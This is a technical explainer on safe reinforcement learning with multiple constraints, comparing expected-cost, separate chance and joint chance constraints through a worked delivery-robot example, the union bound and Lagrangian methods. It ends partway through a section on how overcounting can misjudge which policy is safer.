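# Satisfying several safety constraints at once in reinforcement learning

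## Reinforcement learning under safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers have used it to play games, control robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. In many of these uses, the agent should also satisfy safety constraints. A mobile robot, for example, should stay out of certain areas and get home before its battery runs out, and it fails if it does only one of these. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to earn reward while respecting such constraints. Having more than one constraint adds a difficulty, because a policy can satisfy each with high probability and still violate at least one of them more often than its designers will accept.

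Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and an episode is one run of the task, here of T steps. Since both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the same policy can produce different episodes, and the ordinary goal is to maximise the average total reward per episode. Many papers also discount later rewards so that they count for less than early ones, but this is unnecessary when episodes have a fixed length.

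The constrained Markov decision process adds safety costs. At every step the agent collects a reward and also a cost for each condition, typically 1 if the step breaks the condition and 0 if it does not. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and the framework had room for several conditions from the start: the publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays down while raising throughput. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, give a modern statement. Write R for the total reward of an episode and C_i for the total cost of condition i. The problem is then to

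maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C_i] ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m,

where E stands for the average over episodes, m is the number of conditions and d_i is the limit for condition i. Each of the m inequalities is an expected-cost constraint.

### Averages and probabilities

A chance constraint limits a different quantity. Call it a violation of condition i when the agent breaks that condition at any step of the episode, whether once or many times. The chance constraint requires

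P(violation of condition i) ≤ δ,

where δ, the tolerance, is the largest violation probability that the designer accepts. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, brought this form into reinforcement learning. They marked certain states as error states, defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering one, and looked for good policies whose risk stays below a threshold that the user sets. Their test case was a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, with inflows that vary at random.

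A limit on the expected number of violations, E[C], and a chance constraint can give different results for the same policies. Suppose two policies each run for a hundred episodes. The first violates a condition once in every episode. The second violates it a hundred times in the last episode and never in the other ninety-nine. Both average one violation per episode, so E[C] = 1 for both, and any limit on E[C] either admits both policies or rejects both. Their probabilities of violating the condition in an episode are 1 and 0.01, so a chance constraint with a tolerance of 0.10 rejects the first policy and admits the second.

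Whether to limit the average number of breaches or the chance of any breach depends on the damage breaches do. If each breach does its own separate damage, like wear on a joint, it is sensible to limit the average, whereas a chance constraint treats a hundred breaches in one episode as no worse than one. If the first breach already ruins the mission, the average is the wrong measure. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give planetary exploration as an example of the second case, because one violation may be catastrophic and satisfying the constraint "on average" does not fit the purpose.

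Damage can vary widely between episodes even when a policy is optimal under a limit on average damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small task. The agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns it to the same state, or right, which ends the episode. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the best policy among those that look only at the present state goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5, the average damage is five units. The number of times the agent goes left in an episode follows a geometric distribution, from which we can calculate that one episode in six ends with no damage, about one in three with more than five units, and about 13 in 100 with more than ten. A policy that goes left exactly five times and then right has the same average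 reward and damage but never exceeds five units, and a constraint on expected damage does not distinguish between the two policies.

Learned policies show the same pattern. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a simulated car in two ways to drive to goals in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning. When they limited the average cost, the average stayed slightly below the budget, but single episodes often exceeded it, some by more than a factor of two. When they penalised only the cost above the budget, the car exceeded the budget by far less and lost relatively little reward. This penalty is not a chance constraint either, since it still depends on how large an overrun is. They also note that, at worst, a limit on the average permits a mixture of rare catastrophes and frequent excessive caution.

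*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), among others, therefore calls the expected-cost constraint the more lenient of the two. This is true for commonly used limits, such as the car task's budget of 25 units of cost per episode, but not for every limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a suitable choice of cost makes the expected-cost constraint imply the chance constraint, though the two are still not equivalent. In the example above, a limit of 0.10 on the average cost would guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.10, but it would also rule out the second policy, whose violation probability is only 0.01.

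A stricter constraint than either would require that no episode ever break a condition. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sauté RL* that some settings call for this, since a plane that lands safely with probability 0.99 may not be good enough. In a random environment, however, there may be no policy that meets this requirement. Even an agent that has behaved well so far can reach a state from which every available action is unsafe. The method for planetary exploration mentioned above avoids this problem by assuming an emergency stop that resets the episode. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats safety in every possible episode as the ideal but settles for safety with high probability, which means tolerating some chance of a violation.

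The phrase "with high probability" has a second use in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects during learning meets a limit on expected cost. This probability is over the data the method happens to see in training. It does not measure how often a selected policy breaks a condition when it runs, and the paper states that its constraint does not cap the cost of every episode. The tolerance δ instead concerns the episodes of one fixed policy.

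### Why most methods limit the average

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) identify seven common formulations of safety constraints in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Three limit an expected value: the total cost of an episode, the number of visits to unsafe states, or the cost at each step. Three others require a limit on the total cost or on the cost at every step to hold with probability one. The seventh, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any time in the episode. Here "joint" means that a single probability covers all the time steps for one safety condition. When there are several conditions, it must cover all of them too.

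The survey's table of representative work lists more than twenty papers under expected total cost and four under the joint chance constraint. The table is a selection, so the ratio is only a rough indication, but the survey explains the difference by noting that expected total cost has the same form as expected total reward. Both are sums over steps, so a reward plus a weighted cost is another reward, and existing algorithms can work on it unchanged. The probability of a violation is not such a sum, because a breach at step 40 adds to it only if there was none in the first 39 steps, and the reward at step 40 would have to reflect that. The survey calls the joint chance constraint quite challenging to solve directly and notes that most earlier work either makes a simplifying assumption, such as known linear dynamics, or replaces the constraint with a more cautious one.

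Wachi and colleagues expect stricter formulations to increase safety and usually reduce reward, and they would choose between them based on the application's needs. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the lost reward results from the designer's safety requirement and how much from replacing that requirement with a stricter one.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a problem with expected-cost constraints is the Lagrangian method. It moves each constraint into the objective with a penalty weight λ_i, the multiplier, which is never negative:

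E[R] − λ_1 (E[C_1] − d_1) − … − λ_m (E[C_m] − d_m).

With fixed multipliers, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward at each step is the original reward minus the weighted costs. The algorithm improves the policy for a while, runs some episodes, measures the average cost for each constraint and adjusts the multipliers. If the measured average is above d_i, λ_i rises in proportion to the excess, so violating constraint i is penalized more heavily. If the average is below d_i, λ_i falls, but never below zero. For example, with a limit of 1, a multiplier of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, a measured average of 3 raises the multiplier to 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.7. Sootla and colleagues explain why this targets the right problem: for any fixed policy, the multiplier that makes the objective worst is zero if the constraint holds and infinite if it does not, so only policies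 that satisfy the constraint can do well under the worst multiplier.

In practice the multiplier lags behind the policy. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) compared the multiplier's update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated past error. Such a controller overshoots and oscillates, and the agent violates its constraint during each overshoot. They added terms that react to the present error and its rate of change, which damped the oscillations. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), too small a multiplier allows violations during learning, while one that is too large at the start slows learning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still aims to reduce oscillation and proposes another controller, which it tests only in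 simulation. A policy trained with a Lagrangian method may therefore violate its constraint because training was imperfect, even if the constraint was well chosen.

### A delivery robot with four routes

The running example from here on is a delivery robot, and each delivery is one episode. A full model would use the robot's position and battery charge as the state and every turn as an action. In this simplified version, the robot only chooses one of four routes before it starts, and chance determines everything else. Condition A is that the robot stays out of a restricted zone, and condition B is that it doesn't run out of battery. The figures are hypothetical and simple enough that a reader can check every later calculation by hand.

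| Route | Reward | P(A broken) | P(B broken) | P(both broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Express | 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each probability is for a whole delivery. The final column gives the probability that the robot breaks both conditions in the same delivery. On the fast route, 6 of every 8 deliveries that enter the zone also end with a flat battery. On the other three routes, the two failures never occur in the same delivery.

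The robot may also choose its route at random before it sets off. Its expected reward and its probabilities of breaking the constraints are then weighted averages of the rows. For instance, a robot that tosses a fair coin between slow and fast earns 7.5 on average, breaks A with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.05, and breaks both in the same delivery with probability 0.03.

The tolerance is δ = 0.10. An operator still has to decide whether it applies to the violation probabilities of A and B separately or to the joint violation probability, which is the probability that the robot breaks A, B or both in a delivery.

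## Separate guarantees and joint guarantees

If the tolerance of 0.10 applies to each condition separately, the delivery robot is allowed to take the express route, which breaks each condition with that probability and earns the highest reward, 11. But the route never breaks both conditions in the same delivery, so one delivery in five breaks one of them. The probability that a route breaks at least one condition is the probability that it breaks A plus the probability that it breaks B, minus the probability that it breaks both, since the sum counts that case twice.

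| Route | Reward | P(A broken) | P(B broken) | P(A or B broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Express | 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If the tolerance applies to the final column instead, express is not allowed and the best choice is the fast route, with a reward of 10. Choosing between routes at random doesn't improve on this. For example, a robot that takes express on three deliveries in eight and slow on the other five meets the limit exactly but earns only 7.25 on average.

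Separate chance constraints limit the probability of violating each condition, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability of violating at least one of them. Violating any condition counts as a joint violation, so a joint limit of δ also keeps each condition's violation probability within δ. Separate limits of δ do not guarantee that the joint probability stays within δ, as the express route shows.

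### Over conditions and over time

The route table gives probabilities for whole deliveries, which hides the individual steps. In general, let V_it be the event that the agent breaks condition i at step t. The joint violation probability is the probability of the union of all these events, over m conditions and T steps:

P(V_it occurs for at least one i from 1 to m and at least one t from 1 to T).

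A designer could also take the union over conditions only, over steps only, or over neither, so there are four different guarantees. For example, a hypothetical policy might run for 100 steps under two conditions and break each condition with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps and the other condition.

| Guarantee | Probability that it limits | Value for this policy |
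|---|---|---|
| Each condition at each step | P(V_it), for every i and t | 0.001 |
| All conditions at each step | P(V_it for some i), for every t | 0.002 |
| Each condition over the episode | P(V_it for some t), for every i | 0.095 |
| All conditions over the episode | P(V_it for some i and some t) | 0.181 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, this policy satisfies every guarantee in the table except the one that covers all conditions over the episode.

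A "joint" guarantee can cover several time steps together or several conditions together, depending on the paper. In control theory, "joint" usually refers to time, and the survey by Wachi and colleagues follows this usage. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) contrasts joint constraints, which cover the entire trajectory, with stage-wise constraints, which cover each time step separately. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) also calls the joint kind "mission-wide", and its stagewise constraint covers only the next state, given the current one. In optimisation, "joint" usually refers to conditions. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, call a chance constraint joint because it contains several inner constraints.

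Reinforcement learning papers with several conditions often guarantee each condition separately over the whole episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) calls a policy (1 − δ)-safe for a set of states if it stays inside the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper notes that this is stricter than an earlier definition that judged each step alone. For m safe sets, however, it imposes m separate limits with tolerances δ_1, …, δ_m. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) does the same for accumulated costs, requiring the discounted total for condition i to stay within a budget d_i with probability at least 1 − δ_i. Under the paper's assumptions, its algorithm returns, with high probability, a policy that meets all these limits. With ten conditions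 and δ_i = 0.01, such a policy could still break at least one condition in up to one episode in ten.

Designers can instead combine the conditions into one safe set from the start. Mestres and colleagues did this when they trained a humanoid robot to walk. Their set required a base height of at least 0.67 metres, limited roll and pitch, and a centre of pressure inside the area spanned by the feet. Breaking any of these conditions is a violation, so the share of episodes with at least one violation, shown in their training curves, estimates the joint violation probability. They trained with a cumulative cost because a cost that only recorded whether the whole episode was safe tended to stall learning.

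### How much the separate probabilities leave open

Write p_i for the probability that the agent breaks condition i at some point in the episode. If nothing else is known, the joint violation probability can lie anywhere between the Fréchet limits, which bear the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(p_1, …, p_m) ≤ joint violation probability ≤ min(1, p_1 + … + p_m).

The lower limit holds because every episode that violates the condition most likely to be violated is a joint violation. The joint probability equals this limit when all the other violations fall in those same episodes. The sum on the right is the union bound, and the joint probability equals it when no two conditions fail in the same episode. If the violations are independent, the agent avoids all of them with probability (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_m), so the joint violation probability is one minus this product, which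 lies between the two limits.

For the fast route, the Fréchet limits on the probability of violating at least one constraint are 0.08 and 0.16. Independent failures would give 0.154, but the true value is 0.10 because most of the failures coincide. For the express route, the limits are 0.10 and 0.20, and the true value is 0.20 because the failures never coincide.

The range widens quickly as conditions accumulate. If the agent breaks each condition in 1% of episodes, the figures are as follows.

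| Number of conditions | Lower limit | Independent violations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 1% | 86.6% | 100% |

A supplier who certifies that a system meets each of 200 requirements in 99% of episodes has said very little about how often it meets all of them in the same episode.

Where a real system falls in this range depends on what makes its conditions fail. The power-grid model in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) is close to the favourable end. Every generator has an upper and a lower output limit, and all generators adjust in the same direction in response to one random number, the total power mismatch. So for any two generators, the mismatches that push one over its upper limit include all those that push the other over. If each limit is violated with probability at most ε, then the probability that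 at least one generator exceeds its upper limit is also at most ε, and the same goes for the lower limits. The probability that any generator limit is violated is therefore at most 2ε, however many generators there are. The limits on transmission lines don't share this structure.

In *On probabilistic constraints induced by rectangular sets and multivariate normal distributions*, Van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues (2009) planned the release of water from two connected hydroelectric reservoirs over 32 intervals of 15 minutes. Each reservoir had an upper and a lower water limit in each interval, which makes 128 limits in total. One plan satisfied each limit with probability 0.90, but the probability that it satisfied all 128 was only about 0.32, and the water crossed at least one limit in 68 of 100 simulated inflow scenarios. When they instead imposed a joint constraint, which required the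 plan to satisfy all the limits together with probability 0.90, the water crossed a limit in 10 of the 100 scenarios, and the plan's objective value was only about 3% lower.

A success probability of 0.32 is poor, but it is far higher than it would be if the limits were independent. If each of 128 independent limits were met with the target probability of 0.90, only about one scenario in 700,000 would stay within all of them. One reason for the difference is that water levels carry over from one interval to the next, so breaches cluster in the same scenarios. Another is that many limits were broken less often than the target allowed. In 17 of the 32 intervals, the larger reservoir stayed within its levels in every scenario.

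### One constraint on the worst condition

Geng and Xie date the first chance-constrained programme to 1958. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) studied problems that restrict the joint probability of satisfying several constraints. In one of its models, the constraints are linear and their right-hand sides are random, such as uncertain demands for several products. If the right-hand sides are independent, the joint probability is the product of the probabilities of satisfying each constraint. Most solution methods required concave constraints, and the constraint on this product was not concave for many common distributions. Miller and Wagner showed that taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, makes the constraint concave for an important class of problems. *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints*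 later extended this result to some nonlinear models with independent right-hand sides. Independence is a strong assumption for a reinforcement learning agent, though, because the same states and actions usually affect all its constraints.

There is also an exact way to turn several conditions into one. Suppose that condition i holds when a number g_i is at most zero. For the robot, g_A could be how far it has strayed into the restricted zone, and g_B the charge it still needs minus the charge it has. All conditions hold exactly when the largest of these numbers is at most zero, so the joint chance constraint is equivalent to

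P(max(g_1, …, g_m) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Over an episode, the maximum covers every step as well as every condition. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) extends a method from one condition to several by replacing them with an equivalent single condition on the maximum.

The new constraint is shorter to write but usually no easier to satisfy. Its probability still depends on how the conditions vary together, and Geng and Xie note that calculating it requires an integral over many dimensions. This is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also warn that taking the maximum can destroy useful structure in the original conditions. For example, if g_i has a normal distribution and the decision shifts its mean but not its spread, requiring g_i ≤ 0 with probability 0.90 means keeping the mean about 1.28 standard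 deviations below zero. *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules* (Guigues and Henrion, 2016) explains that ordinary linear programming is enough for linear conditions of this kind with a linear objective. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so the simple formula no longer applies. According to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), the maximum makes some approximation techniques intractable but works with most techniques based on sampling.

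The reservoir planners could work with the joint probability because they assumed normally distributed inflows with known correlations, and good numerical codes exist for that case. A reinforcement learning agent usually knows no such distribution. It can estimate the joint violation probability by running episodes and counting those with any breach, but the count doesn't show which condition failed or which action caused the failure. When the conditions concern accumulated costs, the agent must also keep track of each one even after they are merged. Lu and Yi add the remaining budget for every condition to the agent's state. If each budget can take ten values, three conditions turn every original state into 1,000.

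### What limits on average cost leave open

Expected-cost constraints give even less information about the joint probability. In the delivery example, suppose each condition has a cost of 1 for every delivery that breaks it. The fast route then has an expected cost of 0.08 for both A and B. A robot that takes the express route on three-quarters of its deliveries and the slow route on the rest has the same expected costs, since 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08. But its joint violation probability is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the fast route.

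Any pair of limits on the two expected costs either admits both policies or excludes both. The Lagrangian method gives them equal penalties whatever the multipliers are, so it ranks them only by reward. Here it would select the fast route, which earns 10, over the mixture, which earns 9.5. If the fast route earned 9, the method would select the mixture, even though the mixture has a higher joint violation probability.

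The uncertainty grows when one episode can contain several breaches of the same condition. With ten breaches of A and ten of B in a hundred episodes, the share of episodes with a violation could range from 0.01 to 0.20. Two limits of 0.10 would keep the probability of a violation in an episode at or below their sum. With budgets like the 25 units per episode in the car task, the sum is far above 1, so the limits do not restrict that probability.

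### Choosing between the two requirements

A joint limit is the natural choice when any one failure ruins the episode. A walking robot that falls has failed whether it tilted too far or put its weight in the wrong place. A joint limit is also the better choice when the list of conditions is partly arbitrary. A designer might specify the restricted zone as one area or as ten rooms. If each room has its own tolerance of 0.10, the robot can enter one of them on every delivery and still comply. A joint limit on entering any part of the zone is equally strict however the designer divides it.

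Some joint tolerances are impossible to meet. In the reservoir study, Van Ackooij and colleagues calculated that no release plan of the kind they considered could satisfy all the limits with a probability above 0.95. No such plan could therefore have met a joint tolerance below 0.05, so it is useful to calculate the highest achievable probability before choosing δ.

Separate tolerances make more sense when some harms are much worse than others. Suppose entering the zone may injure someone, while a flat battery only takes up half an hour of a technician's time. A joint limit of 0.10 would permit a robot that never runs out of battery but enters the zone on one delivery in ten. With separate tolerances, we can set a stricter limit for the more serious harm, such as 0.001 for the zone and 0.10 for the battery. Paternain and colleagues give essentially this reason for their separate δ_i, which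 allow "different levels of safety" for different sets of states.

It can also matter who bears each harm. The middle and fast routes have the same joint violation probability, 0.10, and the same risk for people in the zone, 0.08. But technicians would have to fetch a stranded robot four times as often on the fast route, and a joint limit doesn't prevent this. The joint probability is also a poor measure of total harm if harms to different people add up. A hundred deliveries cause ten failures on average on the middle route and sixteen on the fast one.

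*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* warns that policies under joint constraints can be "controversial" for many applications. One possible reason is that once the robot has entered the zone, that delivery already counts in full towards the joint violation probability, so running out of battery as well adds nothing. If saving charge reduces reward, the best policy may then stop saving it. Under a separate limit on B, running out of battery would still count.

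Designers can impose a joint tolerance δ together with a separate tolerance δ_i for each condition. A separate tolerance has an effect only if it is below δ, because the joint limit already keeps every condition within δ. The joint limit has an effect only if δ is below the sum of the separate tolerances. For the robot, an operator might combine a joint limit of 0.10 with a limit of 0.05 on flat batteries. The best policy then picks the middle or fast route with equal probability. It breaks B with probability 0.05 and at least one condition with probability 0.10, and it earns 9.

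With many conditions, it may be more practical to group them by the kind of harm and give each group its own joint limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) allows this by using several chance constraints, each of which can cover many conditions. Guigues and Henrion go further and handle each type of condition on a reservoir differently. The turbines' operating limits are physical, so they must hold with probability one. Falling below the minimum water level only means lost sales, which the model subtracts from the profit. The upper level protects a reserve for floods. No price was available for exceeding this level and no plan could rule it out, so the level has a joint chance constraint over the whole planning period.

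## The union bound, over constraints and over time

A joint limit is hard to enforce directly because the joint violation probability is hard to optimise. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, provides a substitute that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

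### Two proofs

Take the events V_it, one for each condition at each step, and number them A_1, …, A_n, so that n = mT. Let B_k be the event that A_k happens and none of A_1, …, A_(k−1) does. No two of the B_k can happen together, and one of them happens exactly when at least one of the A_k does. Each B_k is also part of A_k, so

P(A_1 or … or A_n) = P(B_1) + … + P(B_n) ≤ P(A_1) + … + P(A_n).

The bound doesn't require the events to be independent or to follow any particular distribution, so it holds for every policy in every environment.

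The second proof counts breaches. Let N be the number of events A_k that happen in an episode, which means one unit for each condition broken at each step. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative reaches the value a with probability at most its average divided by a. For example, if 10% of episodes have five breaches or more, the average must be at least 0.5. Setting a = 1 gives

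P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

The left side is the joint violation probability. The right side is the sum of the probabilities P(A_k), because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This is the union bound again, and its sum is the average number of breaches per episode.

### From a joint probability to an expected count

The bound turns a joint chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint in three steps. First, replace the joint violation probability with the sum of P(V_it) over all conditions and steps, which is at least as large. Second, write each P(V_it) as the average of a number c_it that is 1 if the agent breaks condition i at step t and 0 otherwise. Third, take the average of the whole sum instead of summing the averages. The new constraint is

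E[sum of c_it over all i and t] ≤ δ.

The cost at each step is the number of conditions the agent breaks at that step, and the limit equals the tolerance. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues derive this result for a single set of unsafe states. They call the new constraint a conservative approximation because every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the joint chance constraint, but the reverse may not be true.

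The hypothetical 100-step policy from the previous section violates each of two constraints with probability 0.001 at every step. The union bound on its joint violation probability is the expected number of violations, 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2, and the actual probability is 0.181. The two are close because few episodes contain more than one violation.

The count suits reinforcement learning because, unlike the joint violation probability, it is a sum over steps. Each violation adds one to it, regardless of what happened earlier in the episode, so the Lagrangian method can treat the count like any other expected cost.

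Researchers still rely on the bound for this reason. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to replace joint constraints with individual ones that have an analytical form. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, recent methods in constrained reinforcement learning either use Boole's inequality to keep the problem tractable or assume that no violation occurs after a known time step.

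### Planning with a known model

Dynamic programming finds the best action in each state by working backwards from the last step of an episode. It requires a total that can be written as a sum over steps. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, point out that earlier constrained versions could not handle joint chance constraints because these cannot be written as such a sum. Their method instead limits the expected number of steps in unsafe states to δ, and adds a penalty of λ for each such step. For any fixed λ, dynamic programming then finds the best policy. An outer search raises λ if the policy's expected count is above δ and lowers it if the count is below δ.

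The delivery robot's four routes illustrate the search. We add one to a delivery's count if the robot enters the restricted zone and another one if its battery runs out, so a route's expected count is P(A broken) + P(B broken). The last three columns give the reward minus λ times the expected count.

| Route | Reward | Expected count | λ = 20 | λ = 30 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 0.04 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
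| Middle | 8 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.16 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Express | 11 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

With λ = 20, the express route has the highest score, but its expected count of 0.20 is above the tolerance of 0.10. With λ = 30, the fast route has the highest score, but its count of 0.16 is still too high. With λ = 40, the middle route has the highest score, and its count is exactly 0.10. The search then converges to λ ≈ 33.3, where the middle and fast routes tie, and returns the middle route, which has a reward of 8. No random mixture of routes with an expected count of 0.10 or less has a higher expected reward.

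The fast route would have earned 10, and it satisfies the joint chance constraint, since the robot breaks at least one condition in exactly 10% of deliveries. The bound excludes it because the 6% of deliveries that break both conditions count twice, so the loss of 2 comes entirely from the bound.

An earlier conference paper on the method, *Joint chance-constrained dynamic programming* (2012), used a search for λ that converges exponentially, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. It also derived bounds on the error in the objective. One test simulated a Mars entry, descent and landing with real terrain data and four million states at each time step.

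If the final policy's expected count is at most δ, so is its joint violation probability. The planner must know the probability of every transition between states to calculate that count. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists the 2015 method as guaranteeing safety but not optimality. One possible reason is that the method searches only deterministic policies, which never choose at random. If the limit in the route example were 0.13, the search would still return the middle route, even though a robot that tossed a fair coin between the middle and fast routes would meet that limit and earn 9.

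Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, contrasts Ono and colleagues' method with one that puts an arbitrary penalty on failure states. Such a penalty cannot explicitly bound the probability of mission failure. Their method also penalises failure, but it adjusts the penalty until the resulting policy meets a stated limit.

### Learning without a model

Paternain and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience. For each safe set, they require the probability of being inside it, averaged over all steps, to exceed a threshold. A threshold of 1 − δ_i would be too weak, because with δ_i = 0.10 and episodes of 100 steps, it would allow a policy that spends ten steps outside the set in every episode.

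They therefore raise the threshold to 1 − δ_i/T, where T is the number of steps. In the example this is 0.999. If the unsafe probability averages at most 0.001 over 100 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.10, so the tightened requirement is equivalent to the expected-count constraint. Any policy that satisfies it stays inside the set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ_i.

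To ensure that such a policy exists, their theorem assumes that there is a policy whose probability of ever leaving set i during the episode is at most δ_i/T, for every i. In the example, the designer would accept a violation in one episode in ten, but the theorem assumes that some policy leaves the set in at most one episode in a thousand. The factor of 100 covers the worst case, in which an agent that leaves the set stays outside for all 100 steps. If every violation lasted a single step, a policy that left the set in one episode in ten would already satisfy the constraint, so the assumption is often much stronger than necessary.

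The theorem covers each constraint separately over the episode. To guarantee all of them jointly, we apply the union bound a second time, over constraints, and choose tolerances δ_i that sum to at most δ. This leaves open how to divide δ among the constraints.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the penalised problem with the best multipliers has the same optimal value as the problem with expected-count constraints. This assumes bounded rewards, at least one policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin, and no restriction on the form of the policy. If the policy is a neural network, the difference is at most proportional to the network's approximation error. In principle, then, using multipliers loses almost no reward, and the reward lost relative to the joint chance constraint comes from constraining the expected count instead. In practice there is also training error. The convergence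 proof assumes that, for each set of multipliers, the learning algorithm finds a policy close to the best one, and Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based algorithms do not guarantee this.

In the paper's experiment, an agent crossed a square area to reach a goal while avoiding five obstacles, each with a required safety level of 0.999. After about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, the average measured safety met the requirement for all five. The easiest obstacle ended with a multiplier of 1.128 and the hardest with 2.835. The researchers then trained agents with one fixed weight for all obstacles. The agent trained with 1.128 did not reach the required safety level, and the one trained with 2.835 was safe but earned less reward than the agent with adjusted multipliers. This supports the objection to arbitrary penalties, since nobody could have known either number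 before training.

### When the bound is exact and when it is loose

The error in the bound has an exact formula. An episode with N breaches adds N to the count but only one violation to the joint probability, so the excess is N − 1 if there is any breach and zero otherwise. Averaging over episodes gives

E[N] − P(N ≥ 1) = E[max(N − 1, 0)].

The union bound overstates the joint violation probability by the average number of breaches per episode after the first. It is exact when no episode contains more than one breach, as on the slow, middle and express routes. On the fast route, 6% of deliveries contain a second breach, so the bound is 0.16 while the joint violation probability is 0.10.

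Conditions often fail together because their failures share a cause. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares its method, on drone and driving problems, with a baseline that applies Boole's inequality to every constraint at every time step. It describes the baseline as conservative because the inequality neglects correlations in the uncertainty. In the paper's model, some uncertain parameters stay fixed for a whole run, so one unfavourable value can cause breaches at many steps.

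Long violations can make the bound much looser. Suppose the delivery robot enters the restricted zone on 8% of deliveries and takes 20 steps to get out each time. Condition A alone then has an expected count of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, which is sixteen times the tolerance of 0.10. To meet the tolerance, the robot could enter the zone on at most 0.5% of deliveries. In general, if every violation lasts L steps, limiting the expected count to δ limits the violation probability to δ/L.

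The number of steps also depends on how finely the designer divides time. A 20-second visit to the zone counts 20 times if the robot chooses an action once a second, but 200 times if it chooses ten times a second. The expected-count constraint becomes ten times stricter, even though the robot's path and the designer's tolerance haven't changed.

If the task ends at the first breach, as when a vehicle crashes, the designer can end the episode there so that later steps aren't counted. Otherwise, the designer can count only the first breach in each episode. These first breaches are the events B_k from the first proof, so their expected count equals the joint violation probability, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* also shows. However, counting this way requires a safety flag in the state to record whether the agent has already broken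 a condition.

### A safer policy that no penalty selects

Overcounting can also make the safer of two policies look less safe. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid and colleagues describe two policies with the same expected performance in a three-step task. The first becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe. The second becomes unsafe with probability 0.2, but only at the last step. The first policy is safer, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the second.

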